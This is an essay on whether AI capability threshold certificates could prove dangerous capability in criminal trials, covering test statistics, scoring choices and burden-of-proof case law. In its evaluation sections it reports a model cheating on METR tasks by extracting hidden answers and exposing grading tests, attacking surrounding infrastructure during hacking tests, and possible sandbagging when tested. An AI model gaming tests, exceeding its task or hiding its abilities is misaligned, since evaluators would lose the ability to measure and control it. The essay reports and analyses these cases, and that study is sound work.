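Scoring produced the widest disagreement in any recent public evaluation of a frontier model. METR (2026), a research non-profit, tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June on a set of software tasks. METR usually measures a model's 50 per cent time horizon, which eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains as the estimated time a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon has about an even chance of completing a job that would take a skilled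 person two hours.

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model that METR had tested with the same basic software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others it added code to its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests that METR would use to grade its work. The three obvious ways for METR to treat those attempts gave very different results.

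| How METR treated the cheating attempts | Estimated 50 per cent time horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its standard method) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out altogether | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | None given; beyond the range that METR considers reliable |

METR considered none of these a robust measurement. It still judged the model to be below OpenAI's "critical" threshold for AI self-improvement, because OpenAI's other benchmark results and the long-term trend suggested that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. That reasoning is a reasonable way to advise the public about risk, but it would be much harder to defend in a criminal trial, where the prosecutor would need to prove what this particular model could do.

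If a statute set the limit at a time horizon of 50 hours, the model would be under it when cheating counts as failure and over it under either of the other two rules, even though all three estimates come from the same runs. Even undisputed estimates are imprecise. METR estimated a time horizon of 162 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an earlier OpenAI model, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes.

Scoring is harder for a hacking threshold, because breaking the rules of a computer test is often a form of hacking. Suppose that in 3 of the 14 successful runs in the running example, the model found an answer file that the certifier had left on the practice network by mistake. Counting those runs as successes gives 70 per cent, counting them as failures gives 55 per cent, and leaving them out gives 11 in 17, or about 65 per cent. If the attack in the statute means getting past a company's defences, finding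 a stray file isn't the same thing, although it may worry a security expert just as much. The certifier should specify in the protocol how to score such runs, so that it doesn't make the choice after seeing which answer puts the developer over the threshold.

### When a positive result is probably wrong

Even an accurate test gives many false alarms if few of the tested models are over the capability threshold. As a hypothetical example, suppose a government tests 1,000 models, of which 100 are over the threshold. If the test flags 90 per cent of those 100 and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the other 900, it flags 90 models correctly and 45 wrongly, so a third of the flagged models are false alarms.

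| | Over the line | Under the line | Share of positives that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models tested | 100 | 900 | |
| Positive on one test | 90 | 45 | 67 per cent |
| Positive on two fully independent tests | 81 | About 2 | 97 per cent |
| Positive on two tests, if half the false alarms recur | 81 | About 23 | 78 per cent |

How often a positive result is right depends on how many of the tested models are over the line. Suppose a test catches 90 per cent of the models over the line and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the harmless ones. If 100 out of 1,000 models are over, the test correctly flags 90 and wrongly flags 45, so a third of its positive results are wrong. If only 1 per cent of the models were over, a positive result would be right about 15 per cent of the time. If prosecutors tested only models they already had good reason to suspect, and half of those were over, it would be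 right about 95 per cent of the time.

Nobody knows the real proportion for frontier models. There are few of them, and each generation is more capable than the last, so old results are a poor guide. The error rates are also hard to establish, because evaluators have few models whose true abilities they know independently of testing. Engineers, by contrast, can calibrate a breathalyser with air that contains a known amount of alcohol. An expert who told a jury that a threshold certificate was 97 per cent reliable would need to explain where both the proportion and the error rates came from.

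The jump from 67 to 97 per cent also requires the second test's errors to be independent of the first's. This is seldom true when two certifiers examine the same model. They may use the same public tasks, which were in the model's training data, or the same marking software, with the same bug. Both may rely on what the developer tells them about the model. If a shared flaw causes half of the false alarms to recur, two positives are right about 78 per cent of the time, only modestly better than one. A second certifier adds more if it writes its own tasks and harness and starts without knowing the first result.

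In *People v. Collins* (1968), the California Supreme Court overturned a robbery conviction after the prosecutor had multiplied the supposed frequencies of features such as a beard, a moustache and a partly yellow car, as if they were independent. He arrived at odds of 1 in 12 million that another couple would match. He had no evidence for the frequencies, and the features were not independent, since many men with beards also have moustaches.

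Even a sound figure of 97 per cent would not settle whether there was reasonable doubt. Suppose 97 of the 100 models on a developer's servers are over the threshold. An employee deploys one of the 100, and nobody can find out which. The chance that it was over the threshold is 97 per cent, but few people would want to convict him on that alone, since the prosecution has no evidence about the model he deployed. Test results are better evidence because they concern the right model, but jurors still have to ask whether anything specific might have gone wrong with the test. A judge who fixed the standard at 97 per cent would also be accepting in advance that up to three convictions in a hundred might be mistaken.

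### Why a success proves more than a failure

If an AI model breaks into a hardened system without help, that proves it can break into that system. Evaluators don't need a statistical model to reach this conclusion, but they would need records showing that no person helped, that the answer was not in the training data, and that the target's normal defences were switched on.

OpenAI's later evidence on Astra is largely of this kind. OpenAI reports that the model found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and built a working attack that ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to give an ordinary user account full control. Contamination is unlikely to explain these results because the flaws were new. A court would still want an outside expert to check the logs, since OpenAI is reporting on its own product.

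A genuine success proves only what the model did. One break-in would not prove that a model meets the running example's threshold of succeeding in at least half of attempts, and it may not prove much about harder targets. "The Last Ones" has no active defenders or defensive software, and the model faces no penalty for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. Similarly, ARC Prize noted that its games, unlike much of the real world, have fixed rules and definite goals, and it declined to call Astra a general intelligence.

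A failure is harder to interpret than a success. Ten failures in ten runs give an exact 95 per cent confidence interval of 0 to about 31 per cent for the success rate. That is good evidence that the model succeeds less than 50 per cent of the time with those tools and that budget, but weak evidence that nobody could do better with other tools. In April, AISI reported that Mythos Preview had not completed "Cooling Tower", which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. It warned that the failure did not necessarily show weakness at industrial attacks, because the model had got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of the simulation. A newer checkpoint completed it a few weeks later. This doesn't prove that the April version had the ability, but anyone who had used the failed test to judge what the model line could do would soon have been wrong.

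Models may also fail because they do not try. In tests based on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI gave models very difficult hacking tasks and watched whether they would attack the surrounding infrastructure instead. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 56 per cent of tests. Astra never did, although OpenAI's other results show that it is the more capable attacker. An evaluator who treated Astra's restraint as inability would have underestimated what it can do.

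A model might also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. Stelling and colleagues list sandbagging, in which a model conceals a dangerous capability, among the problems that could undermine risk management. METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about the evaluation environment, and warned that if later models misbehaved much less, they might have learnt to avoid detection. Deliberate underperformance, like deception by a developer, mainly makes a model look less dangerous than it is. A model can't easily fake a successful attack, though it can complete one by cheating on the test.

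### What evaluators are allowed to see

Outside evaluators usually have less access than they need. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts access into three levels. With black-box access, evaluators can send requests to the model and read its answers. Grey-box access adds some of the model's internal data, such as the probability it gave each possible next word. With white-box access, evaluators can examine everything inside the model and train it further. The paper also counts information about the model and time to test it as part of access, and evaluators often get too little of both. AISI and Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5.

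Poor access mostly causes evaluators to miss capabilities. Limits on the number of requests to a public product may leave them with too few runs for a statistically sound result. Further training can help show whether a model that refuses to write attack code is able to write it, but few outsiders get permission to train the model. Developers can partly make up for this by supplying a version without the usual refusals. OpenAI gave METR a "railfree" version of GPT-5.6 Sol, the final version, and the model's unedited reasoning.

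Charnock and colleagues argue that better access can also reduce false alarms, because evaluators have time to repeat a surprising result and enough information to understand it. A certifier with five days might see 14 successes in 20 runs and have to either certify that result or decline to. With a month, it could do 100 runs, read the logs and find that a stray answer file explained the successes. Avoiding false alarms probably matters more to a criminal court than catching missed capabilities, because a false alarm could help to imprison an innocent developer, which is worse than letting a guilty one go free.

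Deeper access may lead the certifier to test a version of the model that the developer never deployed. OpenAI notes that its published exploit-development results for Astra came from a configuration for approved security work, and that the default product is more restricted. If a statute forbids deploying a model that can carry out an attack, the drafter has to say whether safeguards are considered in judging what the model can do. If they are, the certifier must test the model with its safeguards on and try to get around them. Otherwise, a version that doesn't refuse requests may be the fairest test of the underlying ability.

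### "Cannot rule out"

Companies often act on a possible capability before establishing that it exists. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra. It paused internal work on the model that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. On 1 September, after further tests and successful attacks on hardened systems, OpenAI said it now believed Astra met the "critical" threshold.

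"We cannot rule out that the model has this capability" is true of every model that has the capability and of many that don't, so a prosecutor would be wrong to treat the August statement as an early version of the September one. In the earlier example, a developer's model succeeded in 8 of 20 runs before release, which gives an exact interval of about 19 to 64 per cent. From those runs, the developer could not rule out a true success rate above 50 per cent, but nobody could have proved one either.

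A precautionary policy can require protections before anyone has shown that a model is dangerous. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 in 2025 with stronger protections against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse, although it had "not yet determined" whether the model required them. Its policy at the time required stronger protections if a model reached the relevant threshold, or if the company had not yet established that the model was far enough below it. Restricting a model on those terms is reasonable, just as a hospital may isolate a patient while it waits for a test result. In a criminal court, however, any remaining uncertainty about the capability would count against the prosecutor.

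In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that it would "treat the model as having" a capability called CB-1, roughly the ability to help make known chemical or biological weapons, in reference to Claude Mythos 5. It judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed the threshold for CB-2, which concerns novel weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". More recently, Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5.5 with the same protections as an earlier model, again "treating it as having CB-1 capabilities". A company can decide to treat a model as dangerous for many reasons, including the cost of a more conclusive test. A threshold certificate based on that decision would therefore confirm that the company was cautious, not that the model had the capability.

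These declarations can still help a prosecutor with other parts of a case. A public statement that a company cannot rule out a capability is good evidence that its executives knew of the risk, which matters if the offence covers recklessness. It might also help persuade a judge to issue a search warrant for the company's test records. To prove the capability itself, the prosecutor would need a model that had actually carried out the attacks, as OpenAI had by September, and someone outside the company who could confirm it.

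## How a certificate can and cannot affect the burden of proof

A signed threshold certificate gives a prosecutor good evidence of capability, but jurors may still doubt it. If legislators leave the certificate as ordinary evidence, jurors weigh it like any other expert's findings. Legislators who want it to have more legal force could try to strengthen it in three ways. They could invite jurors to draw a permissive inference from it, which jurors are free to reject. They could create a mandatory presumption, which jurors must accept unless the defendant disproves it. At the extreme, they could make the certificate conclusive, so that no evidence could disprove it.

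The choice matters most when jurors are unsure. In the running example, the certifier reports 14 successes in 20 runs. Suppose a defence expert testifies that the model may have copied some of its answers from a file left on the practice network. The jurors accept the rest of the prosecution's case but can't decide whether the expert is right. The table shows what a judge might tell them under each version of the statute.

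| Effect of the certificate | What the judge tells the jury | Who loses if the jury is undecided about capability |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary evidence | "The certifier says the model completed the attack in 14 of 20 runs. Give that whatever weight you think it deserves. You must acquit unless the prosecution has proved the capability beyond reasonable doubt." | The prosecutor |
| Permissive inference | "If you accept that the certifier issued this certificate, you may infer that the model had the forbidden capability, but you do not have to. The prosecution must still prove it beyond reasonable doubt, even if the defendant has offered no evidence." | The prosecutor |
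| Mandatory presumption that the defendant may rebut | "If you accept that the certifier issued this certificate, you must find that the model had the forbidden capability, unless the defendant has convinced you that it probably did not." | The defendant |
| Conclusive proof | "If you accept that the certifier issued this certificate, you must find that the model had the forbidden capability. Ignore any evidence that the certifier was wrong." | The defendant, whatever the jurors think of the test |

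The last column concerns jurors who share the same doubt. If some are sure and others are not, the jury is deadlocked and the prosecutor can usually retry the case.

A permissive inference probably helps the prosecutor a little, even though the prosecutor still loses if the jurors are undecided. The jurors hear from the judge, and not just from the prosecutor, that they can reasonably infer the capability from the certificate.

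### What American courts allow

*In re Winship* concerned a 12-year-old boy whom New York accused of taking $112 from a woman's purse. The judge acknowledged that the evidence might not be enough for a criminal conviction, but New York then used the lower civil standard for children. The Supreme Court ruled in the boy's favour but did not settle which facts count as elements of a crime.

A presumption of capability that a developer had to disprove would have the same defect as the Maine rule that the U.S. Supreme Court rejected in *Mullaney v. Wilbur* (1975). Maine judges told jurors that an unlawful, intentional killing was murder unless the defendant proved that he had acted in the heat of passion after sudden provocation, which made it manslaughter. Stillman Wilbur said he had attacked a man in a frenzy after a sexual advance. He faced life in prison for murder but at most 20 years for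 manslaughter, and jurors who were undecided about provocation had to choose murder. The justices unanimously held that prosecutors had to disprove provocation once the evidence properly raised it.

A legislature can't solve this by giving the presumption a milder name, because appeal courts ask what the jurors could have understood. David Sandstrom admitted killing a woman but denied that he did it purposely or knowingly. The judge told the jury that "the law presumes that a person intends the ordinary consequences of his voluntary acts". Montana's highest court said this only required Sandstrom to produce some evidence of a different intention. In *Sandstrom v. Montana* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court pointed out that nobody had told the jurors this. They could have thought that the presumption could not be rebutted, or that Sandstrom had to prove he lacked the intent, and either would have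 been unconstitutional. An instruction that "the law presumes a certified model to have the capability" would have the same problem, even if the legislature only meant to suggest an inference.

A presumption can still shift the burden of proof to the defendant even if jurors are told that he may rebut it. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Francis v. Franklin* (1985), Raymond Franklin, an escaping prisoner, had shot a man through a front door as the man slammed it. Franklin said the gun had gone off by accident. The judge told the jury that the law presumed people to intend the natural and probable consequences of their acts, "but the presumption may be rebutted". During deliberations, the jurors asked about intent and accident, heard the instructions again, and convicted him ten minutes later. The Court held, by five votes to four, that the instruction was unconstitutional because jurors could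 have thought that Franklin had to persuade them the shooting was an accident. The judge had also told them that the state must prove every element beyond reasonable doubt, but a juror could easily have believed that the presumption was enough to prove intent.

The U.S. Supreme Court has also rejected conclusive presumptions, which are worse for the defendant. In *Carella v. California* (1989), the judge told jurors that a customer who kept a rental car more than five days after the agreement expired "shall be presumed to have embezzled" it. The Court held that such instructions undermine the presumption of innocence and take over the jury's job of finding the facts. The customer might have been ill or misread the date. A developer whose certifier left an answer file on the network would have at least as good a reason to want the jury to hear about the file.

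*United States v. Gaudin* (1995) makes it very difficult for legislators to argue that the capability question belongs with specialists because jurors are bad at judging software. Prosecutors accused Michael Gaudin of making false statements on documents for federally insured mortgages. The offence covered only material statements, roughly those capable of influencing the agency's decision, and the judge told the jury that these statements were material. The government defended this partly by arguing that materiality was a legal question. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, holding that jurors must decide every element of an offence, including one that requires them to apply a legal standard to the facts. If capability is an element, neither a judge nor a certifier can decide it for them.

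Permissive inferences are still allowed. In *County Court of Ulster County v. Allen* (1979), police stopped a car for speeding and saw two large handguns in a 16-year-old passenger's open handbag. A New York statute treated a gun's presence in a car as presumptive evidence that everyone inside possessed it. The trial judge told the jurors that they could infer possession but could also ignore the presumption, even if the defendants offered no evidence. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the convictions of the three men in the car by five votes to four. It held that such an inference is valid if, on the facts of the case, the conclusion more likely than not follows from the fact the prosecution has proved. But if the inference is the only basis for finding guilt, the proved fact must be enough to establish guilt beyond reasonable doubt.

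A threshold certificate would often, but not always, pass the weaker test. In the earlier example, where a test flags 90 per cent of the models over the threshold and 5 per cent of those under it, a positive result is more likely right than wrong only if more than one in 19 of the models tested is over the threshold. That would probably be true if the certifier tested a model because of specific warning signs, but it might not be if the certifier screened every new model on the market.

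The stricter test matters if the prosecutor has no other evidence of capability. By the logic of *Allen*, the certificate alone would then have to prove the capability beyond reasonable doubt. A result of 14 in 20 probably wouldn't, because luck could too easily explain it. The prosecutor would have a much better case, and much less need for a statutory inference, with 70 successes in 100 runs, logs of complete attacks and a certifier who can explain away the stray file.

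One option lies between a permissive inference and a presumption that the defendant must disprove. A statute could require the developer to produce some evidence against the certificate, after which the prosecutor would have to prove capability in the usual way. In *Franklin*, the U.S. Supreme Court expressly left open whether a statute may do this. In *Allen*, the Court suggested that if almost any evidence would do, the presumption might have no more effect than a permissive inference. If the developer produced no evidence, a judge who told jurors that they must find the capability would be doing much the same as the judge in *Gaudin*. It would be safer to tell them that they may find it, which is a permissive inference. That is probably as much force as an American statute can safely give a certificate on an element of a crime.

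### Making harmlessness a defence

A legislature could instead stop making capability an element. The model is *Patterson v. New York* (1977), which the U.S. Supreme Court decided two years after *Mullaney*. Gordon Patterson shot his estranged wife's former fiancé after seeing the two together through a window. New York defined murder as intentionally causing someone's death, but a defendant could reduce the crime to manslaughter by proving, on the balance of probabilities, that he had acted under extreme emotional disturbance.

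To a defendant, New York's law looks almost identical to Maine's, since in both states a jury that couldn't decide whether the killer had lost control had to convict him of murder. But the Court upheld New York's law by five votes to three, because prosecutors there had to prove everything in the definition of murder. Maine's definition included the absence of provocation, which the law presumed.

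Congress could copy New York by making it a crime to deploy, without a licence, any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. A developer would have a defence if it proved that its model probably could not complete the specified attack in at least half of attempts. The judge would tell the jury: "If the prosecution has proved unlicensed deployment of a model above that size, you must convict unless the defendant has convinced you that the model probably lacked the capability." The prosecutor would not need a threshold certificate to open the case, but would keep it to answer the developer's evidence. If the jury was undecided about the model's capability, the developer would lose.

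The Court gave some good arguments for allowing this kind of defence. It quoted Charles Breitel, chief judge of New York's highest court, who thought that without this option, legislators would write broader crimes and leave out the exceptions. The Sanders–Casar bill shows how that might happen, since it would stop all work on large systems without a charter, whatever the systems can do. A developer might prefer having to prove a defence to having none. Breitel also thought it fair to put the burden on the defendant when the defendant has better access to the evidence. A developer has the model, the training records and enough computers to run the test many times.

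But a developer who has the model may honestly not know whether somebody with better tools could bring out a hacking ability, whereas a driver knows whether she has a licence. The defence would be workable if the statute fixed the tools and budget, so that 30 successes in 100 runs would normally be enough. If developers had to prove that nobody could ever raise the score, hardly any could succeed.

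Justice Lewis Powell, dissenting in *Patterson*, thought the majority had let legislators shift the burden just by rewording a statute. He suggested that a state could define murder as physical contact that leads to death and leave the defendant to prove he had no guilty state of mind. In the same way, Congress could make it a crime to deploy any computer program and leave programmers to prove theirs was safe.

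The *Patterson* majority accepted that there must be limits, but described only the extreme cases. It quoted *McFarland v. American Sugar Refining Co.* (1916), which concerned a Louisiana law presuming that a refiner who systematically paid less for sugar in Louisiana than in other states was part of a monopoly. The U.S. Supreme Court held in that case that a legislature may not "declare an individual guilty, or presumptively guilty, of a crime". The majority added that legislators cannot make an indictment, or proof of who the defendant is, create a presumption of all the other facts needed for guilt.

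Under the U.S. Supreme Court's reasoning, the defence also has to be separate from the crime. The Court stressed that New York's defence did not negate any fact that prosecutors had to prove. If Congress kept the words "knowingly deploying a dangerous model" but required developers to prove that their models weren't dangerous, it would repeat Maine's mistake.

Second, what prosecutors must still prove should be enough to justify the punishment. New York had at least proved that Patterson killed someone on purpose. Deploying a large model without a licence is closer to running an unlicensed laboratory, and many people who did it would have harmed nobody. Several years in prison might be defensible for that, but 20 years would be very hard to justify unless the model was dangerous, which prosecutors would no longer have to prove. A court might still uphold the sentence, because American judges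 seldom strike down prison terms as too long.

Under *Apprendi*, Congress cannot use a presumption of capability to raise a two-year maximum sentence to twenty years. *Patterson* suggests, however, that Congress could set the maximum at twenty years and let developers reduce it to two by proving that their systems lack the capability. A defendant could fairly complain that these laws are nearly the same. The *Apprendi* majority's partial answer was that legislators who want the second version must openly threaten every unlicensed developer with twenty years in prison, and voters and industry may stop them.

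### Reverse burdens outside the United States

English law starts from much the same rule. Reginald Woolmington killed his wife with a shotgun and said it had gone off by accident while he was threatening to shoot himself. The judge told the jurors that once the prosecution had proved the killing, Woolmington had to satisfy them that it was not murder. In *Woolmington v DPP* (1935), the House of Lords quashed his conviction and held that the burden of proving guilt stays on the prosecution throughout the trial. But it made exceptions for insanity and for any statute that put the burden on the defendant, and Parliament has since passed many such statutes.

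Since the Human Rights Act 1998, judges have softened some of them by interpretation. In *R v Lambert* (2001), police caught a man with a bag that contained two kilograms of cocaine, and he said he didn't know that it held drugs. The statute required him to "prove" his ignorance of an offence that could carry a life sentence. Most of the judges in the House of Lords read this to mean that he only had to raise enough evidence to make it a live issue, after which the prosecution had to disprove it. (Lambert still lost, because his trial had taken place before the Act came into force.)

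In *Sheldrake v DPP* (2004), by contrast, the House of Lords left the burden of proof on the defendant. He had been in charge of a parked car while over the alcohol limit, and had a defence if he proved that he was unlikely to drive before he sobered up. The court left the burden on him partly because his own intentions were central to whether he would drive. In a terrorism case decided at the same time, it reduced a similar burden, requiring the defendant only to produce evidence for the defence, because the offence was serious and an innocent person might find the defence very hard to prove.

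An English court would probably treat a presumption of AI capability more like *Lambert*, because the maximum sentence would be long and the disputed fact would be central to guilt. If it did, the developer would have to produce some evidence that the test was faulty, such as the log entry for the stray answer file, and the prosecution would then have to make the jury sure of the capability. But Parliament could use unmistakable words to place a heavier burden on the developer, and the courts would have to apply it.

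The European Court of Human Rights is more tolerant of presumptions than the US Supreme Court. In *Salabiaku v France* (1988), a man collected a locked trunk at a Paris airport and said he thought it was a parcel of food from Africa. Customs officers found ten kilograms of cannabis inside, and French law presumed that anyone in possession of smuggled goods was guilty of a customs offence. The European Court found no violation, holding that states may use presumptions of fact or law in criminal cases if they keep them within reasonable limits, taking account of what is at stake, and preserve the rights of the defence. The French judges had considered whether he had any real excuse and had not applied the presumption automatically. A 2016 EU directive on the presumption of innocence follows the same approach, and its preamble adds that such presumptions should be rebuttable. The directive does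 not protect companies.

A rebuttable presumption based on a threshold certificate therefore has a reasonable chance of surviving a legal challenge in Europe, at least for an offence with a modest penalty. A conclusive presumption is much less likely to survive, since the defendant in *Salabiaku* lost largely because the French courts had been willing to hear his excuse.

Canadian courts are stricter, but they let the government justify an infringement. In *R v Oakes* (1986), police found a man with eight small vials of hashish oil and about $600. The statute presumed that anyone who possessed drugs intended to traffic in them, unless he proved otherwise. The Supreme Court of Canada held that this violated the presumption of innocence, because a jury could convict someone despite a reasonable doubt. The government could still have saved the law by showing that it was a proportionate way to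 pursue an important aim. It failed at the first step of proportionality, since possession of a small quantity of drugs does not rationally suggest trafficking. A well-run capability test is much more closely connected to what it is used to prove, so a Canadian government would have a better argument than it did in *Oakes*, but it would still have to explain why the prosecutor couldn't simply prove that the system has the capability.

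### Breath-alcohol certificates

The nearest precedent for a threshold certificate is the printout from a breath-alcohol machine. Courts have long experience with criminal convictions based on a technical reading and a fixed limit, and several countries give the printout considerable legal force.

Under England's Road Traffic Offenders Act 1988, a court must assume that a driver had at least as much alcohol in her body at the time of the alleged offence as in the specimen she gave later, unless she proves that she drank after driving and would otherwise have been under the limit. The assumption covers only the gap in time, so she can still dispute the machine's reading. In *Cracknell v Willis* (1987), the House of Lords held that a driver may use any relevant evidence to show that the reading was wrong, including evidence of how little she had drunk.

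Legislators might want a similar assumption about time for AI, because a certifier may test a model weeks after the developer deploys it. An expert can confirm that the model's files have not changed, and if they haven't, it's reasonable to assume that the underlying ability hasn't either. But the tools used with the model can change, so a certifier who tests last month's files with this month's software may find an ability that nobody could have brought out on the date in the charge.

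Canada tested how far a legislature can protect a breath-testing machine's readings from challenge. Drivers used to contest readings by testifying about what they had drunk and calling an expert to calculate a lower figure. In 2008, Parliament made this much harder. Drivers had to raise a doubt by pointing to evidence that the machine had malfunctioned or the police had operated it improperly, that this had caused the reading over the limit, and that their true level was under it.

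In *R v St-Onge Lamoureux* (2012), the Supreme Court of Canada upheld the first requirement and struck out the other two. Most of the judges accepted that the machines were reliable when police used them correctly, so it was fair to require evidence of a malfunction or a mistake. But a driver who had raised a real doubt about the machine should not also have to show what difference the fault had made. By the same reasoning, it would be fair to require the developer in the running example to point to the stray answer file, but not to prove that the model would have scored under 50 per cent without it.

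In 2018, Canada's Parliament made breath results conclusive, but only if the prosecutor first proves that the particular machine was working that day. A blank test beforehand must show almost no alcohol, and a calibration check must come within 10 per cent of a known standard. The driver must also give two samples at least 15 minutes apart, and the results must closely agree. If they differ, the law relies on the lower one.

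American courts sometimes give a statutory presumption less force than its wording suggests. California's drink-driving law creates a "rebuttable presumption" that a driver who tests at 0.08 per cent or more within three hours of driving was also at or above that level while driving. The state's standard jury instruction tells jurors that they may draw this conclusion but do not have to. If Congress attached a presumption to a threshold certificate and the courts tried to uphold the statute, they would probably also allow jurors to draw the presumed conclusion without requiring it.

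A breath reading is easier to presume accurate than a model evaluation for several reasons. The legal limit is a concentration of alcohol, and the machine measures that concentration, although it may have to convert from breath to blood. If the law forbids deploying a model that can attack company networks, the certifier has to choose a few networks and argue that they represent the rest. The machine is also much easier to calibrate than a capability test. Finally, the same type of machine tests thousands of drivers in nearly identical conditions, so its faults have a good chance of being found, whereas a certifier may build new software for each generation of models and use it only a few times.

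Even so, in *State v. Cassidy* (2018), New Jersey's Supreme Court ruled more than 20,000 breath tests inadmissible because an officer had skipped a temperature check with a certified thermometer during calibration. If courts can have such problems with a machine that measures one chemical, they should be cautious about presuming the accuracy of a test that involves thousands of lines of recently written code.

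The practical case for presuming that a test was accurate is also weaker for AI than for drink-driving. Alcohol leaves the body within hours, so nobody can repeat the test before trial, and there are so many cases that a full scientific dispute in each would overwhelm the courts. In England, the basic drink-driving offence carries at most six months in prison. A model's files can last indefinitely, and anyone with permission can test them again. Prosecutions for exceeding a capability threshold would be rare, and the Sanders–Casar bill proposes sentences of up to 20 years. With such severe penalties and so few cases, it isn't unreasonable to make the prosecutor prove that each test was accurate.

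A certifier could still borrow some of the safeguards. Before testing the defendant's model, it could run the same attack with an older public model that had succeeded in, say, 30 per cent of several hundred earlier runs. If the older model now succeeded in 80 per cent, that would suggest something was wrong with the practice network. This check would catch a leaked answer file or a broken scoring program, but it would not show that the attack was a good measure of real hacking.

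### Whether jurors would defer anyway

All these rules assume that jurors follow them. Jurors who don't understand the software might treat an official certifier's signature as conclusive, whether the judge said they "may" or "must" accept it. The permissive inference would then shift the burden in practice, and an appeal court would not see this happen. Jacobson (1988) argued in *Mandatory and Permissive Presumptions in Criminal Cases* that the distinction between the two kinds of instruction had caused much confusion and served no practical purpose.

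Experiments give this worry some support. Kagehiro and Stanton (1985), in *Legal vs. Quantified Definitions of Standards of Proof*, found that mock jurors' verdicts differed little between standards when the standards were defined in the usual verbal terms, but did differ when they were defined numerically. For *Are Juries Fair?* (2010), Cheryl Thomas tested real jurors at English courts on a judge's spoken directions, and only about a third fully understood them in the legal terms the judge had used.

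The form of the evidence can also matter more than its strength. In *Naked Statistical Evidence of Liability* (1992), Gary Wells asked people whether a bus company was responsible for an accident. Some were told that the company ran 80 per cent of the buses on the road, and others that a witness who was right 80 per cent of the time had identified one of its buses. Both groups thought it about equally likely that the company's bus was involved, but the second was far more willing to hold the company liable. The statement "this model crossed the threshold" somewhat resembles the witness's identification. Jurors might convict on that statement but hesitate over a result of "14 out of 20", although both describe the same test.

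But jurors don't accept everything an expert tells them. *How Jurors Evaluate Fingerprint Evidence* (Garrett and Mitchell, 2013) found that people gave a fingerprint match less weight when the examiner admitted he could be wrong, whether he did so for the prosecution or under cross-examination. The wording of the match itself, from cautious to nearly certain, made little difference. *Juror Reactions to DNA Evidence* (Schklar and Diamond, 1999) found that mock jurors gave DNA evidence less weight than a statistical calculation would have justified. If that carries over to capability tests, some juries will be too sceptical of a sound certificate.

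Opposing expert testimony is an imprecise remedy for a mistaken certificate. Levett and Kovera (2008), in *The Effectiveness of Opposing Expert Witnesses for Educating Jurors about Unreliable Expert Evidence*, found that an opposing expert made mock jurors more sceptical in general but no better at telling sound research from flawed research. That scepticism helps a guilty developer as much as an innocent one whose certifier made a mistake.

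Most of these experiments used volunteers who read or watched a short version of a trial with no real defendant, so they are only a rough guide. *Allen* is an example from a real jury. Police found handguns in the front of the car, and a machine gun and more than a pound of heroin in the boot. The judge gave the jurors almost identical instructions about both sets of items, but they convicted all four defendants of possessing the handguns and acquitted all four over the contents of the boot. The U.S. Supreme Court took this as evidence that the jurors had understood they could reject the presumption. Chief Justice Warren Burger thought the verdict was more likely a compromise, but even a compromise required them to treat the presumption as optional.

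The formal rule also has effects that don't depend on jurors. If the prosecutor must still prove capability, a judge can acquit when the certificate is too weak for any reasonable jury to convict, and an appeal court can do the same later. The developer's lawyer can tell the jury that her client doesn't have to prove anything, and the prosecutor can't contradict her. But under a conclusive presumption, a juror who found the mistake in the test would have to ignore it.

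Judges can reduce the remaining risk by controlling how jurors hear about the test. They could keep words such as "certified" and "government-approved" out of the trial and let the certifier describe the runs, the failures and the known sources of error. They could also give jurors written instructions. When Thomas did that in her study, the share who fully understood the directions rose to nearly half. Federal judges can already exclude evidence if its tendency to mislead substantially outweighs its value. That may be a good reason to exclude a one-line finding that a model "exceeded the threshold" when jurors can see the 20 results for themselves.

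## Making the official finding itself part of the offence

American legislators cannot force jurors to accept a certificate as proof of capability, but they can define the crime so that jurors need not consider capability. The offence would be deploying a model after an official has found that it is over the threshold and ordered the developer not to deploy it. Lawyers can call such a finding or order a "predicate order", meaning one that is made before the charged conduct and whose existence is an element of the offence.

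Driving while disqualified works similarly. The prosecutor proves that a court disqualified the driver and that she drove anyway. If the court was wrong to disqualify her, she should have appealed, because the court's mistake is not a defence to the driving charge.

In the running example, suppose the certifier reports 14 successes in 20 runs to a government department. On 1 March, the department finds that the model meets the 50 per cent threshold and serves the developer with an order not to deploy it. The developer deploys it on 10 March. The prosecutor must prove that the order was in force, that the developer received it and then deployed the same model, and that the developer had any knowledge the statute requires. An official with a copy of the order and a delivery receipt can prove much of this in a few minutes. If a defence expert offers to testify about the stray answer file, the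 judge may exclude the testimony as irrelevant to whether the order existed.

Formally, the burden of persuasion has not moved. But the trial no longer decides the question the two sides disagree about, whether the system has the dangerous capability, because an official has already answered it, probably under a lower standard of proof. A conclusive presumption of capability would have nearly the same effect, and an American court would strike that presumption down. This statute is legally different because it punishes disobeying the official's order. How much that difference matters depends mainly on whether the developer had a real chance to contest the order first.

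### Five offences that depend on an earlier decision

American law already has offences of this kind, and they leave defendants with very different arguments.

| Earlier official decision | How someone could challenge it before any prosecution | What the accused could say about it at trial |
|---|---|---|
| Wartime price limit | Protest within 60 days, then a special court | Almost nothing, if they had not protested |
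| Deportation order | An immigration appeal, then a court | That an unfair hearing had cost them judicial review |
| Temporary listing of a drug | No direct challenge until the listing became permanent | That the listing was unlawful |
| Emission standard | One federal appeals court, within 30 days | That the rule was not an emission standard at all |
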